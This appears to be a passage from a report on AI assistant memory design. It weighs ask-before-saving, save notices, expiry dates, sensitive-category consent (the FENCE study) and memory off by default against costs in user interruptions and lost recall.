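People also differ on whether an assistant should remember a given kind of information. In a study by Xu and colleagues, 15 participants chose which categories an assistant should keep out of memory. Four chose all of them, while another let the assistant remember their professional background to avoid explaining it again in every chat.

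Some users want an assistant to keep a memory but not let it override what they say now. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a user of a companion app recalled asking for something iced to cool down, and the companion still warned against cold drinks because of a stored preference. The preference may have been a valid entry, and deleting it would have been the wrong correction.

### Designs that rely less on correction

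A developer can reduce the need for corrections by changing what happens when the system saves a memory. Each such change takes some of the user's attention or makes the system miss some facts worth storing.

| Design | Cost in interruptions | Cost in lost recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before saving | One question for each entry | Anything the user refuses or ignores |
| Show a notice at saving | Small | None |
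| Give entries an expiry date | None at first, but users may have to repeat facts | Lasting facts that expire too soon |
| Require consent for sensitive types | Small, if users choose the types in advance | Useful facts about health and private life |
| Keep memory off by default | One decision | Everything, for users who never switch it on |

Asking before saving gives users the most control. Zhang and colleagues' interviewees in China wanted a chance to consent when the assistant creates a memory. But in the chats that produced memories, Dash and colleagues found about one for every eleven exchanges, and being asked that often would be tiresome. Taheri and colleagues discussed a control that would let users choose whether each message is remembered, and four of the eight participants who considered it turned it down. One said she couldn't define in advance when a fact would matter.

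The earlier formula can help decide when the system should ask the user before storing a note. Let *q* be the harm of interrupting the user, and assume the user always answers correctly. Asking has an expected value of *pB* − *q*, because the system stores the note only if it is right. With an 80 per cent chance of being right, a food preference is worth 0.6 if the system stores it without asking and 0.8 − *q* if it asks, so asking is better only if *q* is below 0.2. For the health guess, storing without asking is worth −1 and leaving it out is worth 0, so asking is better if *q* is below 0.8. However, *q* may be much larger for a sensitive guess, since the question itself can upset people.

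*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) describes a related method for AI agents that carry out tasks. The agent can ask up to a fixed number of optional questions. Before it asks one, a second call to the model checks the question against the information the agent already has, then approves, replaces or blocks it. An assistant could similarly limit its questions about memories, saving them for entries that would do real harm if they were wrong.

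A notice interrupts less and loses nothing. Meta AI already shows one when it saves a detail, and Jarin and colleagues recommend that notices include the type of information, the purpose and how long the company expects to keep it. Notices make mistakes easier to correct while the user still remembers what they meant, but they do little for people who overlook them. They also suit background synthesis poorly, because the system writes those memories when no conversation is open, though it could show the changes at the start of the next one.

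Expiry dates are meant to remove facts that go out of date. A participant in Taheri and colleagues' study suggested setting time limits by category, so that the assistant would forget a project once it was finished and everything else after a year. A single limit for all facts works badly. With a 90-day limit, "User is in Singapore" would be wrong for nearly three months before it was deleted, and "User is vegetarian" would be deleted while still true. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) describes a system in which facts fade at different rates depending on their category, but acknowledges that its assumptions about how people's lives change may not hold across cultures. An expiry date also leaves a false entry in place until the date arrives.

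Xu and colleagues built FENCE, which lets users choose in advance which of the 15 sensitive categories to protect. A small model checks each message, and if it detects a protected category, the whole conversation stays out of memory and disappears after 24 hours unless the user chooses otherwise. A banner shows which category was detected. When the 15 participants compared FENCE with the conventional memory page, 12 found its behaviour easier to understand, and their median trust rating rose from 3 to 4 out of 5. Mental effort did not fall significantly.

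FENCE's model reproduced 81.7 per cent of the category labels that three researchers had assigned to a set of test messages, but 31.8 per cent of the labels it applied were wrong. Larger models reproduced about 94 per cent, with a similar share of wrong labels. Some of these errors are harmless, since a message wrongly labelled as financial may still belong to another protected category. But about four-fifths of the test messages were sensitive, so in everyday chat a larger share of the alarms would probably be false. Protecting whole conversations makes each false alarm more harmful. One participant pointed out that a long-running chat may contain months of unrelated context, and that a novelist would want the assistant to remember a character's traumatic past.

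Xu and colleagues argue that a missing memory is easier to repair than an unwanted one, because a user can add a memory later but can't fully undo one that shouldn't have been stored. One of Taheri and colleagues' participants, who keeps separate assistants for work and private life, similarly said that "untangling the overlap is harder than instructing them on something new."

Facts that an assistant leaves out of memory can still matter. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a user who asked ChatGPT which vaccinations to get before a trip. A nurse had suggested four. ChatGPT recommended a fifth because of lab results the user had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. An assistant that didn't remember health information by default would have missed the fifth vaccination unless the user had allowed such memories or uploaded the results again.

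Keeping memory off by default would protect people who don't know it exists. Jarin and colleagues describe only one assistant that works this way, Mistral's, and want regulators to encourage others to follow. But people who never find the memory page may never find the switch either, so they would lose memory's benefits along with its mistakes. Taheri and colleagues point out that some users would lose more than others. For a disabled user who types slowly, memory is an accessibility feature because it saves them from explaining the same needs in every chat. Offering the choice during sign-up would reach nearly everyone, but new users would have to decide before seeing what the assistant remembers.
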